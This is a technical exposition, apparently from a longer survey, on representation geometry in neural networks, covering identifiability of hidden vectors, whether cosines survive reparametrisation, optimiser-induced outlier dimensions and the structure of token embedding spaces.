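These examples show that different geometries can produce equal outputs, but a theorem limits how much those geometries can differ. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two softmax models give equal probabilities for every input, a single invertible matrix relates their final hidden vectors. The result applies to models including GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT, provided that the two models' vectors have the same number of dimensions, *d*.

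Let *f*(*x*) be one model's final vector for the context *x*, and *g*(*y*) its unembedding for the token *y*. Let *f*′ and *g*′ be the same things in the other model. The proof takes four steps:

1. Divide the probability of one token by the probability of another. The softmax denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is the dot product of *f*(*x*) with the difference between the two tokens' unembeddings.
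2. Since the two models assign equal probabilities, this dot product is the same in both.
3. Choose *d* pairs of tokens whose unembedding differences are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. With these differences as the columns of the matrices *L* and *L*′, the equalities become *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*).
4. Both matrices are invertible, so *f*(*x*) = *A* *f*′(*x*), where *A* = (*L*ᵀ)⁻¹*L*′ᵀ. The matrix *A* contains nothing that depends on *x*, so it is the same for every context.

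The third step needs at least one more token than there are dimensions. Language models easily meet this condition; GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) state in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the final vectors differ by *A* and the differences between unembedding vectors differ by the inverse transpose of *A*, as in the toy example. Lee and Kondor (2026) show in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that the final vectors can also differ by a shift if the output layer adds a bias to each logit.

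The theorem applies only to the final hidden vectors. Two models with equal outputs can have different numbers of layers, and the proof does not relate one model's intermediate vectors to the other's.

It also requires exactly equal outputs, which separately trained models never achieve. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal outputs are not enough. In their construction, all unembeddings have the same large length, and each final vector is closest in direction to one token's unembedding. A second model has the same arrangement of vectors, but the tokens' unembeddings are swapped around and the final vectors are moved to match. As the unembeddings get longer, both models give almost all the probability to the same token in every context, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, shrinks towards zero. Yet no linear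 map turns one model's final vectors into the other's.

The two models in this construction still assign different probabilities to the improbable tokens, but these differences barely affect the divergence. Nielsen and colleagues obtain a guarantee by using a different distance, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, in which these differences matter. Their warning has some practical relevance, because image classifiers that they trained on the same data had similar accuracy but in some cases substantially different hidden vectors.

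### How far the neighbours move

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) took two small trained networks and, in each, multiplied the hidden vectors by a general invertible matrix and the final classifier's weights by that matrix's inverse. The predictions stayed the same, and the logits changed by only about 0.00001.

In a simple network that classifies handwritten digits, the cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network that classifies small photographs with 68 percent accuracy, the average change was 0.05.

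Cain also listed the ten nearest neighbours of each vector before and after the change. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was about 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 members, so the change replaced about 16 percent of each list, not the roughly 28 percent that Cain infers.

How much the cosines change depends on how unequally the matrix stretches different directions. A rotation left them unchanged. When the matrix stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, the cosines in the photograph network changed by 0.08 on average, and 37 percent of the vectors had a different nearest neighbour.

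Neither network is a transformer, and Cain inserted the matrix at a single hidden layer directly before a linear classifier. Such a change is easiest there, because nothing between the hidden vector and the classifier depends on lengths. Cain notes that residual streams and normalisation layers may restrict the choice of matrix.

### Why a transformer with RMSNorm allows less

RMSNorm divides each vector by its Euclidean length. So if its gains are folded into the adjacent weights and the architecture is fixed, the residual stream can undergo only one shared rotation and one overall rescaling without changing the model's output. Neither changes the angles between stream vectors.

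The larger freedom applies to comparisons between models whose architectures can differ. Suppose a second model is identical to the first, except that it multiplies the output of its final norm by an invertible matrix *A* and its unembeddings by the inverse transpose of *A*. The two models produce the same outputs, but the cosines between their final vectors can differ. The identifiability theorem has to allow for this case because it makes no assumption about how a model produces its final vectors.

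The theorem leads to a stronger conclusion for two RMSNorm models with equal outputs and vectors of the same dimension *d*. With the gains folded, normalisation gives every final vector in both models a length of √*d*, apart from the tiny effect of ε. The matrix *A* that relates the two models must therefore preserve the length of every final vector. If the contexts produce sufficiently varied directions, *A* must be a rotation, so the two models agree on all the angles between their final vectors, although they could still differ in earlier layers.

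Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) obtain a similar result in a different setting in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*. They assume that a few hidden factors, represented as points on a sphere, generate the data. A perfectly trained classifier then recovers the factors up to a linear map if there is no restriction on lengths. If the vectors for the classes have length 1, it recovers the factors up to a rotation and an overall scale, which preserves angles.

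The angles between unembeddings are less constrained than the angles between stream vectors. In a model that stores its gains explicitly, we can multiply the final norm's gain for one coordinate by 3 and divide that coordinate of every unembedding by 3. This leaves the stream, the architecture and the logits unchanged but changes the cosines between unembeddings, as in the toy example. Adding the same vector to every unembedding can also change these cosines, and softmax cancels the resulting shift in the logits.

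Both changes are possible only if the model stores its unembeddings separately from its token embeddings. Otherwise, the changes would also alter the model's input. Folding the gains into the unembeddings and subtracting the average unembedding from each one removes both ambiguities, so anyone who reports cosines between unembeddings in such a model should say whether they did this.

### A well-defined angle that the model may not use

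Angles in the stream survive rotation, but the model's computation does not necessarily depend on them. The norm uses the length of each stream vector, which depends on the angle between the existing vector and what a layer adds to it. If both have length 1, their sum has length 2 when they point the same way and 1.41 when they are at right angles, so the next norm divides by a different number. But no step calculates the angle between the stream vectors of two different tokens. Attention compares tokens only after the query and key matrices have transformed their vectors.

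Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream, and every later matrix gives the second coordinate only a hundredth of the weight it gives the first. The vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.6 but nearly the same effect on the later layers. The vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a higher cosine, 0.8, but the later layers receive twice as much from the first coordinate of one as from that of the other. The second pair is therefore closer by cosine, although the first pair is closer in its effect on the model. The norm doesn't separate the vectors either, because all three have the same length. These results hold in every rotated copy of the model.

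### Fixing the coordinates on purpose

In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) replies to Steck and colleagues that the problem comes from training vectors for one measure and comparing them with another. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, stretching the space usually breaks that requirement, so the stretched vectors are no longer an equivalent solution. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is also 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures give the same list of nearest neighbours.

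Bouhsine stresses that scaling the vectors to length 1 after training is too late. Doing this to the stretched dog vector (0.8, 1.8) gives (0.41, 0.91), whose cosine with cat is still 0.41. Steck and colleagues also list training on cosine as a remedy, so they and Bouhsine disagree mainly about emphasis.

Some stretches change the angles between vectors but leave their lengths at 1, so requiring unit length does not rule out every stretch. For example, the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and are at right angles. Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.22 and their second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but have a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0. A third vector at (1, 0) would rule out this stretch, since its length would become 1.22.

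The rule therefore needs at least as many items as dimensions to exclude all stretches along the axes. If it applies only to the items, it needs *d*(*d* + 1)/2 of them to exclude every linear change except rotations. For 50 dimensions that is 1,275 items, more than the 1,000 in the simulation by Steck and colleagues.

Some models, such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, scale both vectors to length 1 before taking their dot product. Zhao and Li (2026) prove in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* that, with this normalisation, rotations are the only transformations of the vectors that leave the dot products unchanged. Applying softmax to the scores does not rule out any transformations, because it acts after the dot product and does not constrain the vectors.

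Whitening is a linear change that gives a set of vectors equal variance in every direction and no correlations between coordinates. If the vectors have an average of zero and Σ is their covariance matrix, the dot product of two whitened vectors is *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*y*. An invertible linear change *A* turns *x* into *Ax*, *y* into *Ay* and Σ into *A*Σ*A*ᵀ, so every *A* cancels in this product. Cosines measured after whitening are therefore the same in all equivalent copies, even stretched ones.

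Whitening still leaves the rotation undetermined. Zhao and Li fix it by whitening one side and requiring the coordinates of the other to be uncorrelated and in order of decreasing variance. If no two of these variances are equal, only the sign of each coordinate remains undetermined.

Cosines can be uniquely determined and still be uninformative about the items. The zero cosines that Steck and colleagues found always result from whitening without subtracting the average when there are as many dimensions as items, because this puts all the item vectors at right angles. Yao and colleagues cite a related limit on comparisons between models. When there are at least as many dimensions as vectors, a similarity measure unchanged by any invertible matrix cannot distinguish one set of linearly independent vectors from another.

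Whitening also magnifies weak directions. In the digit network, variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the weakest direction about 50 times as much as the strongest. If the weak directions are mostly noise, the whitened cosines will be mostly noise too.

Carrington and colleagues tested a form of whitening against two sets of human ratings. On one set, it raised GloVe's correlation with the ratings from 0.60 to 0.64 but lowered word2vec's from 0.70 to 0.65. On the other set, it improved both. Whitening makes cosines comparable between equivalent models, but these mixed results give no general reason to expect better agreement with human judgement. Another option is to choose an inner product (the rule that assigns lengths and angles) that makes particular concepts independent.

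### Which facts survive which changes

Yao and colleagues organise the matter as a hierarchy of three sets of changes, each containing the one before:

- **Isometries** are rotations combined with a shift of the whole space.
- **Similarities** also allow one overall rescaling.
- **Affine changes** allow any invertible matrix and a shift.

They then sort commonly reported quantities by the largest set of transformations that leaves each one unchanged. The table gives a selection, including three ways of comparing two sets of vectors. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation. Linear CKA compares the dot products between vectors in one set with those in the other. CCA finds linear combinations of the coordinates that correlate across the two sets.

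| Quantity | Isometries | Similarities | Affine changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths and distances | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Procrustes distance | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Angles between directions | Same | Same | Can change |
| Which neighbour is nearest | Same | Same | Can change |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Can change |
| Number of dimensions that the vectors span | Same | Same | Same |
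| Whether one subspace contains another | Same | Same | Same |
| CCA | Same | Same | Same |

The entry for angles refers to angles between directions, such as the difference between two vectors. A shift can change the cosine between two raw vectors, as it did for the unembeddings. Subtracting the average from each vector first prevents this.

Some nontrivial facts survive every affine change. In the toy example, the midpoint of cat and dog is (0.9, 0.3). The stretch moves it to (0.9, 0.9), which is the midpoint of the stretched vectors. If the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen", the steps also remain equal after any affine change. But in real word vectors such steps are only approximately equal, and measuring how close they are requires a distance.

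A claim about the model's function must survive at least the changes that the architecture permits at the reading point. A claim about angles meets this requirement for the residual stream of a folded RMSNorm model, but not for keys. Yao and colleagues consider a claim stronger if it survives more changes than required. Such a claim is also more likely to make sense for a model with a different design.

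One objection is that nobody uses a whole family of equivalent models, and the cosines of one trained model are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues reply, as they do for keys, that generalising such a fact takes evidence from other training runs.

Lee and Kondor add that a model's coordinates are not part of the information they encode, even when we choose to study only that model. A test restricted to a few coordinates can detect a property in one copy of a model and miss it in an equivalent copy that contains the same information.

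This matters more for explaining how a model works than for search. In a search engine that ranks documents by cosine, the cosines only have to work for the stored vectors, and the builders can check that directly. A cosine used to explain how a model works has to be the same in all equivalent copies of the model.

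## How training picks out particular axes

Some coordinates of a trained transformer's residual stream stand out from the rest. This is unexpected, because rotating the stream and the weights together leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The researcher Tim Dettmers found coordinates with values up to 20 times as large as those in any other coordinate. Researchers now call these outlier dimensions.

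If features pointed in random directions, even a large one would spread thinly over all the coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 dimensions, its size in a typical coordinate would be about 1/√1280, or a thirty-sixth, of its length, so a feature of length 72 would add or subtract about 2. To produce an outlier dimension, a feature has to lie close to an axis, so something in the model or its training must treat the axes differently from other directions.

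### The 2023 experiments

Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They ran 128 passages of 1,024 tokens through the model and counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 dimensions had at least one outlier.

They also wanted a test that didn't depend on a threshold, so they chose kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the numbers' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3.

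A stream without special axes should also have a kurtosis of about 3. A random direction is usually drawn by sampling each coordinate from a Gaussian and rescaling the vector, so its coordinates look like Gaussian samples, which have a kurtosis of about 3. The same is true of a sum of several such vectors. Replacing just one of 1,280 Gaussian coordinates with a value 20 times the standard deviation raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74.

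A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features that lie along the axes could have Gaussian values. In the trained model, the kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the same vectors.

LayerNorm was one possible cause of the heavy tails in the activations, since its mean subtraction and its separate gain for each coordinate both depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a form of RMSNorm that has one gain for the whole vector. This model performed as well as the original, and the tails of its activations were, if anything, heavier.

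Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, which suggests that it did not need its original axes to limit rounding error. Rounding error was another possible reason for training to favor particular axes. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping its large features in separate coordinates.

Rounding could still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. Each time a layer read from the stream or wrote to it, the model rotated the vector. This separated the axes of the stream from the axes in which the layers store their weights.

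- In the **shared-rotation** model, every layer used the same rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the vectors had tails as heavy as the original model's once they were rotated into the axes of the layers.
- In the **independent-rotations** model, every read and write had its own rotation. The stream again had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, and the vectors that the layers received had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in the early layers.

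Both models performed essentially as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need special axes to train well. The outliers followed the axes of the weights, and they were large only when all the layers shared those axes. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the most likely cause was Adam, the algorithm that updated the weights. They presented this as provisional because they reached it by eliminating other causes and might have missed one.

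### Why Adam depends on the axes

Each training step calculates the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first step, this amounts to dividing each coordinate of the gradient by its absolute value, so every weight moves by about the same amount.

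Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4) and the learning rate, which sets the step size, is 0.1. A rotation can turn this gradient onto the first axis, where it becomes (5, 0). The table shows how much each method subtracts from the weights.

| | Gradient descent | Adam, first step |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the original axes | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Step in the rotated axes | (0.5, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
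| Rotated step, turned back | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.06, 0.08) |

Gradient descent takes the same step in the original and rotated axes, because *R*(*w* − *ηg*) = *Rw* − *ηRg*, where *R* is the rotation, *w* the weights, *g* the gradient and *η* the learning rate. Adam's step differs in both direction and length between the two sets of axes.

A quarter turn would not have revealed the difference, because Adam's step turns with the gradient. The gradient becomes (−4, 3), and the step changes from (0.1, 0.1) to (−0.1, 0.1). Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, explains that squaring the gradient's coordinates removes their signs and commutes with reordering them, but not with other rotations. Adam's step therefore changes correctly under signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and flip their signs. These are the same changes that Sweeney found for RMSNorm models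 with explicit gains.

Singh also tested this on attention heads, where rotating the queries and keys together doesn't change the attention scores. He trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two models in a pair computed the same function at the start and saw the same data in the same order, but one had rotated query and key weights. In a control pair, the two models differed only by a perturbation of about one part in ten million.

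After one step of Adam, the logits of the rotated pair differed by about 10,000 times as much as those of the control pair. By the end of training, the products of the rotated pair's query and key matrices differed by 56 percent, although a rotation cannot change these products. With stochastic gradient descent, the rotated pair stayed as close together as the control pair. Further training with Adam can therefore make two models with the same outputs diverge.

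This shows that Adam depends on the axes, but not that it produces outliers. *Sliding Networks* (2026) works out one Adam step for a simple network whose weights start as Gaussian samples. The step adds roughly *η* to half of the weights and subtracts roughly *η* from the other half. The resulting distribution is no longer Gaussian, but its kurtosis is below the Gaussian value of 3, since all the weights moved by the same amount. Producing outliers takes many steps that keep enlarging the same coordinates.

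*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) suggests how that growth could continue. Adam divides a gradient by the gradient's own size, so its steps stay about the same length even as the gradient shrinks. In a simulation of a single number with a shrinking gradient, Adam made the number grow steadily, while SGD left it small. This could explain why some stream vectors become so long, though not why their largest components lie along the axes.

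### Adam compared with gradient descent

A more direct test is to train otherwise similar models with different optimisers, as Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) did in *From Attention to Activation* with 130-million-parameter GPT-2-style models. They also invented OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient, calculates Adam's step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back to the original axes.

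In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. "Modified" attention adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so a head can give every token almost no weight.

| Optimiser | Gains in the norm | Attention | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One | Modified | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp (scales each coordinate, as Adam does) | One | Modified | 27.4 | 70.5 |
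| SGD with momentum | One | Modified | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | One | Modified | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | One | Modified | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One | Ordinary | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 26.7 | 380.9 |

The first five rows support the provisional conclusion about Adam. Poor training alone doesn't explain the low kurtosis under SGD, because the SGD model with momentum (a running average of past gradients) predicted text better than the Adam model, though it trained for eight times as long. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) removes that difference by using an image classifier that SGD trains as quickly as Adam. Adam still produced more outliers in every version of the classifier.

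In the last two rows, outliers returned when Kaul and colleagues restored either the separate gains or the ordinary softmax, so Adam's usual axes are not the only cause. Separate gains depend on the axes, so their effect makes sense. The effect of softmax is harder to explain, because attention scores don't depend on the axes of the stream. In longer runs of the GPT-2-style model with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, kurtosis averaged 446 at the first token and 20 at the others. In a Llama-style model of the same size, switching to OrthoAdam without changing the softmax barely reduced kurtosis at the tokens after the first, from 170.0 to 169.5. Making both changes reduced it to 6.9.

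### When rotation makes training slower

The models with built-in rotations trained as well as ordinary ones, but some rotations slow Adam down. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) reports that Adam trains transformers less well when it takes its steps in a randomly rotated parameter space.

A parameter space has one axis for every weight, so a rotation of the whole space can mix weights from different layers. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues report in the 2024 preprint of their paper that such a rotation slowed training by 16 percent for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and by 96 percent for a small image transformer. Rotating each layer's weights separately slowed training less.

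Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron did no significant harm, and GPT-2 trained slightly better with them. For a matrix that reads from the residual stream, these weights form a row with one entry for each stream coordinate. Adam therefore seems to benefit from keeping different neurons and layers apart, not from the particular axes of the stream. This fits the 2023 result that rotating the stream didn't hurt training.

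Some rotations improved GPT-2's training. Maes and colleagues calculated the main directions of each layer's gradient matrix every 200 steps and ran Adam along them. GPT-2 trained better this way than in its standard axes. The final version of the paper adds that Adam's sensitivity to rotation may be related to how close its update matrices are to orthogonal.

### Optimisers that respect rotation

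Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, makes its updates approximately orthogonal. Any gradient matrix *G* can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* contain orthogonal directions and Σ contains the strength of the gradient along each one. Muon sets all the non-zero strengths to 1, so its update is *UV*ᵀ. (In practice it does this to a running average of gradients.) If a rotation changes *G* to *GR*, the update becomes *UV*ᵀ*R*, so it rotates with the gradient.

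Developers have used Muon or variants of it to train large language models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) gives Kimi K2 as an example, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. But developers typically keep Adam or its variant AdamW for the embeddings.

That exception matters for outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, measured an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 1,819 in an Adam-trained model with 1.4 billion parameters. Switching to Muon everywhere but the embeddings reduced it only to 1,575, and using Muon for the embeddings as well reduced it to 361. The full method reduced it to 0.04 while keeping Adam for the embeddings. It adds a norm with a single gain, and learned matrices next to the embeddings and unembeddings that can spread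 large values over many coordinates.

*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that researchers must separate the optimiser's contribution to this result from that of the architecture changes. The partial versions do so to some extent, and they show that Muon alone was not enough to produce the result. A model trained mostly with Muon may therefore still have special axes.

*ARO*, a 2026 optimiser from Microsoft Research and two universities, uses rotation more directly. At each step it calculates a rotation from the gradient, applies another optimiser's update rule in the rotated axes and rotates the result back. It can treat embeddings and unembeddings the same way as other matrices. In tests on models with up to 8 billion active parameters, AdamW needed about 1.3 times as much training as ARO to reach the same loss, and Muon about 1.1 times as much. ARO's designers hypothesise that these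 gains are linked to the rotational symmetry of the residual stream, and they also try sharing one rotation between layers.

### How weight decay and initialisation set a scale

Gradient descent doesn't single out any axes, but other parts of training can restrict the coordinates. For example, weight decay continually pulls the weights towards zero, much like the penalty on squared lengths in the film recommender. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) verifies that rotating a weight matrix leaves the weight decay penalty unchanged.

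In the toy model, cat is (1, 0), dog is (0.8, 0.6) and the reading weights are (2, 1). If all six numbers are learned weights, their squares add up to 7. The earlier stretch by a factor of 3 raises the sum to about 9. Among all stretches of the second axis, a factor of about 1.29 gives the smallest sum, 6.84. The cosine between cat and dog is then 0.72, compared with 0.8 originally and 0.41 after the larger stretch. The neuron receives the same inputs in all three cases, but weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squares, would lead to the cosine of 0.72.

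The starting weights can also determine the scale. Suppose a model depends only on the product of two numbers, *u* and *v*. Very small steps of gradient descent change *u* in proportion to *v*, and *v* in proportion to *u*, so *u*² − *v*² stays constant. If both numbers start at 0.1 and their product has to reach 4, they end at 2 and 2. If they start at 3.87 and 0, they end at 4 and 1.

For two matrices *U* and *V* that affect the output only through *UV*ᵀ, the constant quantity is *U*ᵀ*U* − *V*ᵀ*V*. Singh notes that much of the theory of such models centres on it. Weight decay shrinks this difference exponentially towards zero, so both matrices end up with the same scale in every direction of the space they share, though they can still rotate together.

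If a Gaussian initialisation gives every weight equal variance, rotating the weights gives another equally likely starting point, but stretching them makes the variances unequal. A uniform initialisation is not exactly symmetric under rotation. In two dimensions it fills a square, and an eighth of a turn changes the square into a diamond.

These effects matter most where the architecture allows stretching, such as between queries and keys or between the final norm's gains and the unembeddings. They may help explain why KeyDiff can use cosines between keys even though the outputs don't determine those cosines. But the exact result about *U* and *V* applies to gradient descent with very small steps, and Adam doesn't preserve the difference. Weight decay depends on the axes if the penalty is part of the loss, because Adam then divides the decay on each weight by that weight's own gradient scale.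 AdamW applies the decay separately, so the decay itself stays symmetric under rotation.

### Whether the special axes carry meaning

An outlier dimension is a real feature of a trained model's weights, and anyone who compresses the model has to account for it. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced from −20 to 20 to make room for an outlier, they are 2.67 apart, so 0.1 and 2.5 both round to 1.33. Without the outlier, if the largest value is 3, the spacing can be 0.4.

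Rotation helps because it spreads the outlier over many coordinates. In *KurTail*, Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues choose rotations that reduce the kurtosis of a trained model's activations before compressing the model. Preventing outliers during training also works. When Kaul and colleagues compressed the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, perplexity rose by more than 3,500 after ordinary training, but by about 0.3 after training with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax.

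An axis can be useful for compression without standing for a concept. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates have outliers whatever the input text, and they suspect that these coordinates are a by-product of the optimiser. Before training, Oskin drew a basis at random. He added a penalty that encouraged the first part of the network to keep its activations uncorrelated along those axes. The models adopted this basis, and their performance on language tests did not change, so the task did not require any particular set of axes, at least in these small models.

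An outlier's size is separate from its alignment with an axis. *S2D* (2026) argues that extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of training, partly because outliers disappear under rotation without any loss of performance. But a rotation only spreads a large component over more coordinates. The vector is just as long in that direction, and the model may still depend on it. Similarly, a kurtosis near 3 doesn't rule out a very strong direction in the stream, because that direction could lie far from every axis.

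In a 2026 post, Guda asks what researchers should require before they call part of the stream privileged. He regards unusual statistics as a minimum and also tests the effect of disturbing the directions. He removed the direction of the predicted token and found the directions in which the rest of the stream varied most. Scrambling these throughout generation changed the output after about one token on average, compared with about 23 tokens for a random 12-dimensional subspace. Neither choice of directions depended on the coordinate axes, so the experiment would give the same result in a rotated copy of the model.

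## What distances between token vectors measure in practice

In the embedding matrices of many large language models, a token's closest neighbours are mostly other spellings and forms of the same word. Words with related meanings also tend to be closer than chance, but not as close as forms of the same word. Most pairs of tokens are nearly as far apart as random vectors.

### What the closest neighbours have in common

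In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) calculated the cosine between every pair of token embeddings in dozens of open models. In many of the larger ones, the cosines cluster just above zero, with a tail of higher values. Much of that tail comes from variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Pairs related in meaning but not in spelling, such as "cat" and "dog", have lower cosines. Some tokens are at the centre of clusters, and each is typically the nearest neighbour of ten or more others.

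Guha also tried the best-known word analogy, adding the vector for "woman" to the one for "king" and subtracting the one for "man". With tokens containing "king", "woman" or "women" excluded, "queen" and "girl" were among the 40 tokens closest to the result, but "queen" was not first. Guha takes this as support for the idea that directions encode meaning, but the support is weak because the result still contains the whole vector for "king". Tokens close to "king" will tend to be close to the result whether or not the difference between "man" and "woman" means anything.

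The closeness of "cat" and "Cat" need not come from their letters either, since the two tokens also occur in similar contexts. *Probability Signature* (2025) gives an example that helps separate the two explanations. In one model's training data, the tokens "/a", "/b" and "/c" had very similar distributions of next tokens, most often "\*" or ")", and their embeddings had high cosine similarity. The token "/e" has the same form but never occurred in the data, and its embedding was not similar to the others. In this case, closeness followed use rather than spelling, which is consistent with the distributional hypothesis that linguists developed in the 1950s.

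Comparing embeddings with human judgements tests meaning more directly. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, defined directions by pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", and measured how far each word's embedding lies along them. These positions correlate highly with people's ratings of the same words and reduce largely to three dimensions, much as Osgood's ratings did in 1957. This fits with the low cosine between "cat" and "dog". Cosine counts thousands of dimensions equally, so two words can be similar on the few that people care about and still have a low cosine.

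*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) finds that most tokens have similar neighbours across the language models it compares, so these neighbours are not an accident of one training run.

### Why most pairs are equally far apart

In a space with *d* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so about 99.7 percent of random pairs of vectors of length 1 are between 1.38 and 1.45 apart. In three dimensions, the distances are spread over the whole range from 0 to 2.

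Because distances concentrate in this way, some small cosines are more informative than they look. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 is about 13 standard deviations above the average for random pairs, even though it corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, which is close to a right angle.

It is easy to read too much into lists of neighbours, because every vector has a nearest neighbour, even in random data. Among 50,257 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a typical vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 with its nearest neighbour. A list of neighbours is hard to interpret without a baseline like this.

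Guha places the boundary between incidental and meaningful similarity at two standard deviations above the mean cosine. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the boundary is 0.055. The same rule gives about 0.031 for random vectors. Guha calls the boundary a heuristic. It is lenient, because about 2 percent of a bell curve lies more than two standard deviations above the mean. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token would therefore have more than 1,000 neighbours above the boundary by chance.

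Concentration can also produce hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of disproportionately many other points. In *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen and Macocco (2025) show theoretically that distances do not concentrate when a language model compares its final vector with the unembeddings. Hubs still appear in this comparison, but they are frequent tokens, which are often reasonable guesses for the next word. Word frequency therefore does affect closeness at the output, where it helps prediction.

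### A shared mean and a dominant coordinate

In Guha's other group of models, the average cosine between two token vectors is between 0.1 and 0.9. These vectors are anisotropic, meaning that they point in some directions more than others. The models are mostly smaller, and nearly all of them use the same vectors as token embeddings and unembeddings, although both groups include a few exceptions to this pattern.

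A high average cosine between embeddings can come from a single vector that all the tokens share, though Guha argues that embeddings with such an average cannot serve as distinguishable, nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a shared vector of length 2 and an individual vector of length 1, and the individual vectors are perpendicular to each other and to the shared vector. The cosine between any two embeddings is then 0.8. Subtracting the shared vector reduces every cosine to 0 without changing any of the distances.

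A single large coordinate can have a similar effect. Take the vector (20, 3, 0) and compare it with three others.

| Compared with (20, 3, 0) | Cosine | Cosine without the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 0, 3) | 0.98 | 0 |
| (20, −3, 0) | 0.96 | −1 |
| (5, 3, 0) | 0.92 | 1 |

The last vector differs from the original only in the first coordinate, yet it has the lowest cosine similarity of the three. Subtracting the mean would not fully solve this, because the first coordinate also varies between vectors.

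With more dimensions, a single coordinate has to be larger to dominate the cosine. If two otherwise unrelated vectors have 1,280 coordinates with a typical size of 1, and both have a value of 20 in the same coordinate, their cosine is about 400/1,679, or 0.24. Training can produce outliers 20 times the typical size in the residual stream. One of them would raise the cosine far above the random level of about 0.03 without dominating it, but several together could dominate it.

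Rotation leaves all these cosines unchanged, so the problem comes from a dominant direction. Discarding that direction is safe only if the model makes little use of it, which cannot be determined from the vectors alone.

### Lengths that no layer reads directly

Euclidean distance depends on length, but a transformer normalises each vector before a layer reads it. In the toy model, cat is (1, 0) and dog is (0.8, 0.6), so the distance between them is about 0.63. A third token at (3, 0) is farther from cat, at a distance of 2. But the first layer receives the same input for cat and the third token, apart from the tiny effect of ε, because their vectors point the same way.

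Length still matters later, because each layer adds its output to the original vector, not to the normalised copy. If the layer adds (0, 1) to both tokens, cat becomes (1, 1), a turn of 45 degrees, while the third token becomes (3, 1), a turn of only 18 degrees. The same output turns a longer embedding less, so neither cosine nor Euclidean distance captures exactly how differently the model will treat two tokens.

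### Shells and definitions in GPT-J's embedding space

In *Mapping the semantic void*, a widely discussed post on the forum LessWrong, mwatkins (2023) encountered several of these effects at once. The post examines the token embeddings of GPT-J, an open model whose embedding space has 4,096 dimensions. Nearly all of its 50,257 embeddings have a length of about 2. Their centroid (average) is 1.718 from the origin, and nearly all of them are about 1 from the centroid. The post concludes that the tokens occupy the intersection of two hollow shells, and illustrates this with a ring in three dimensions.

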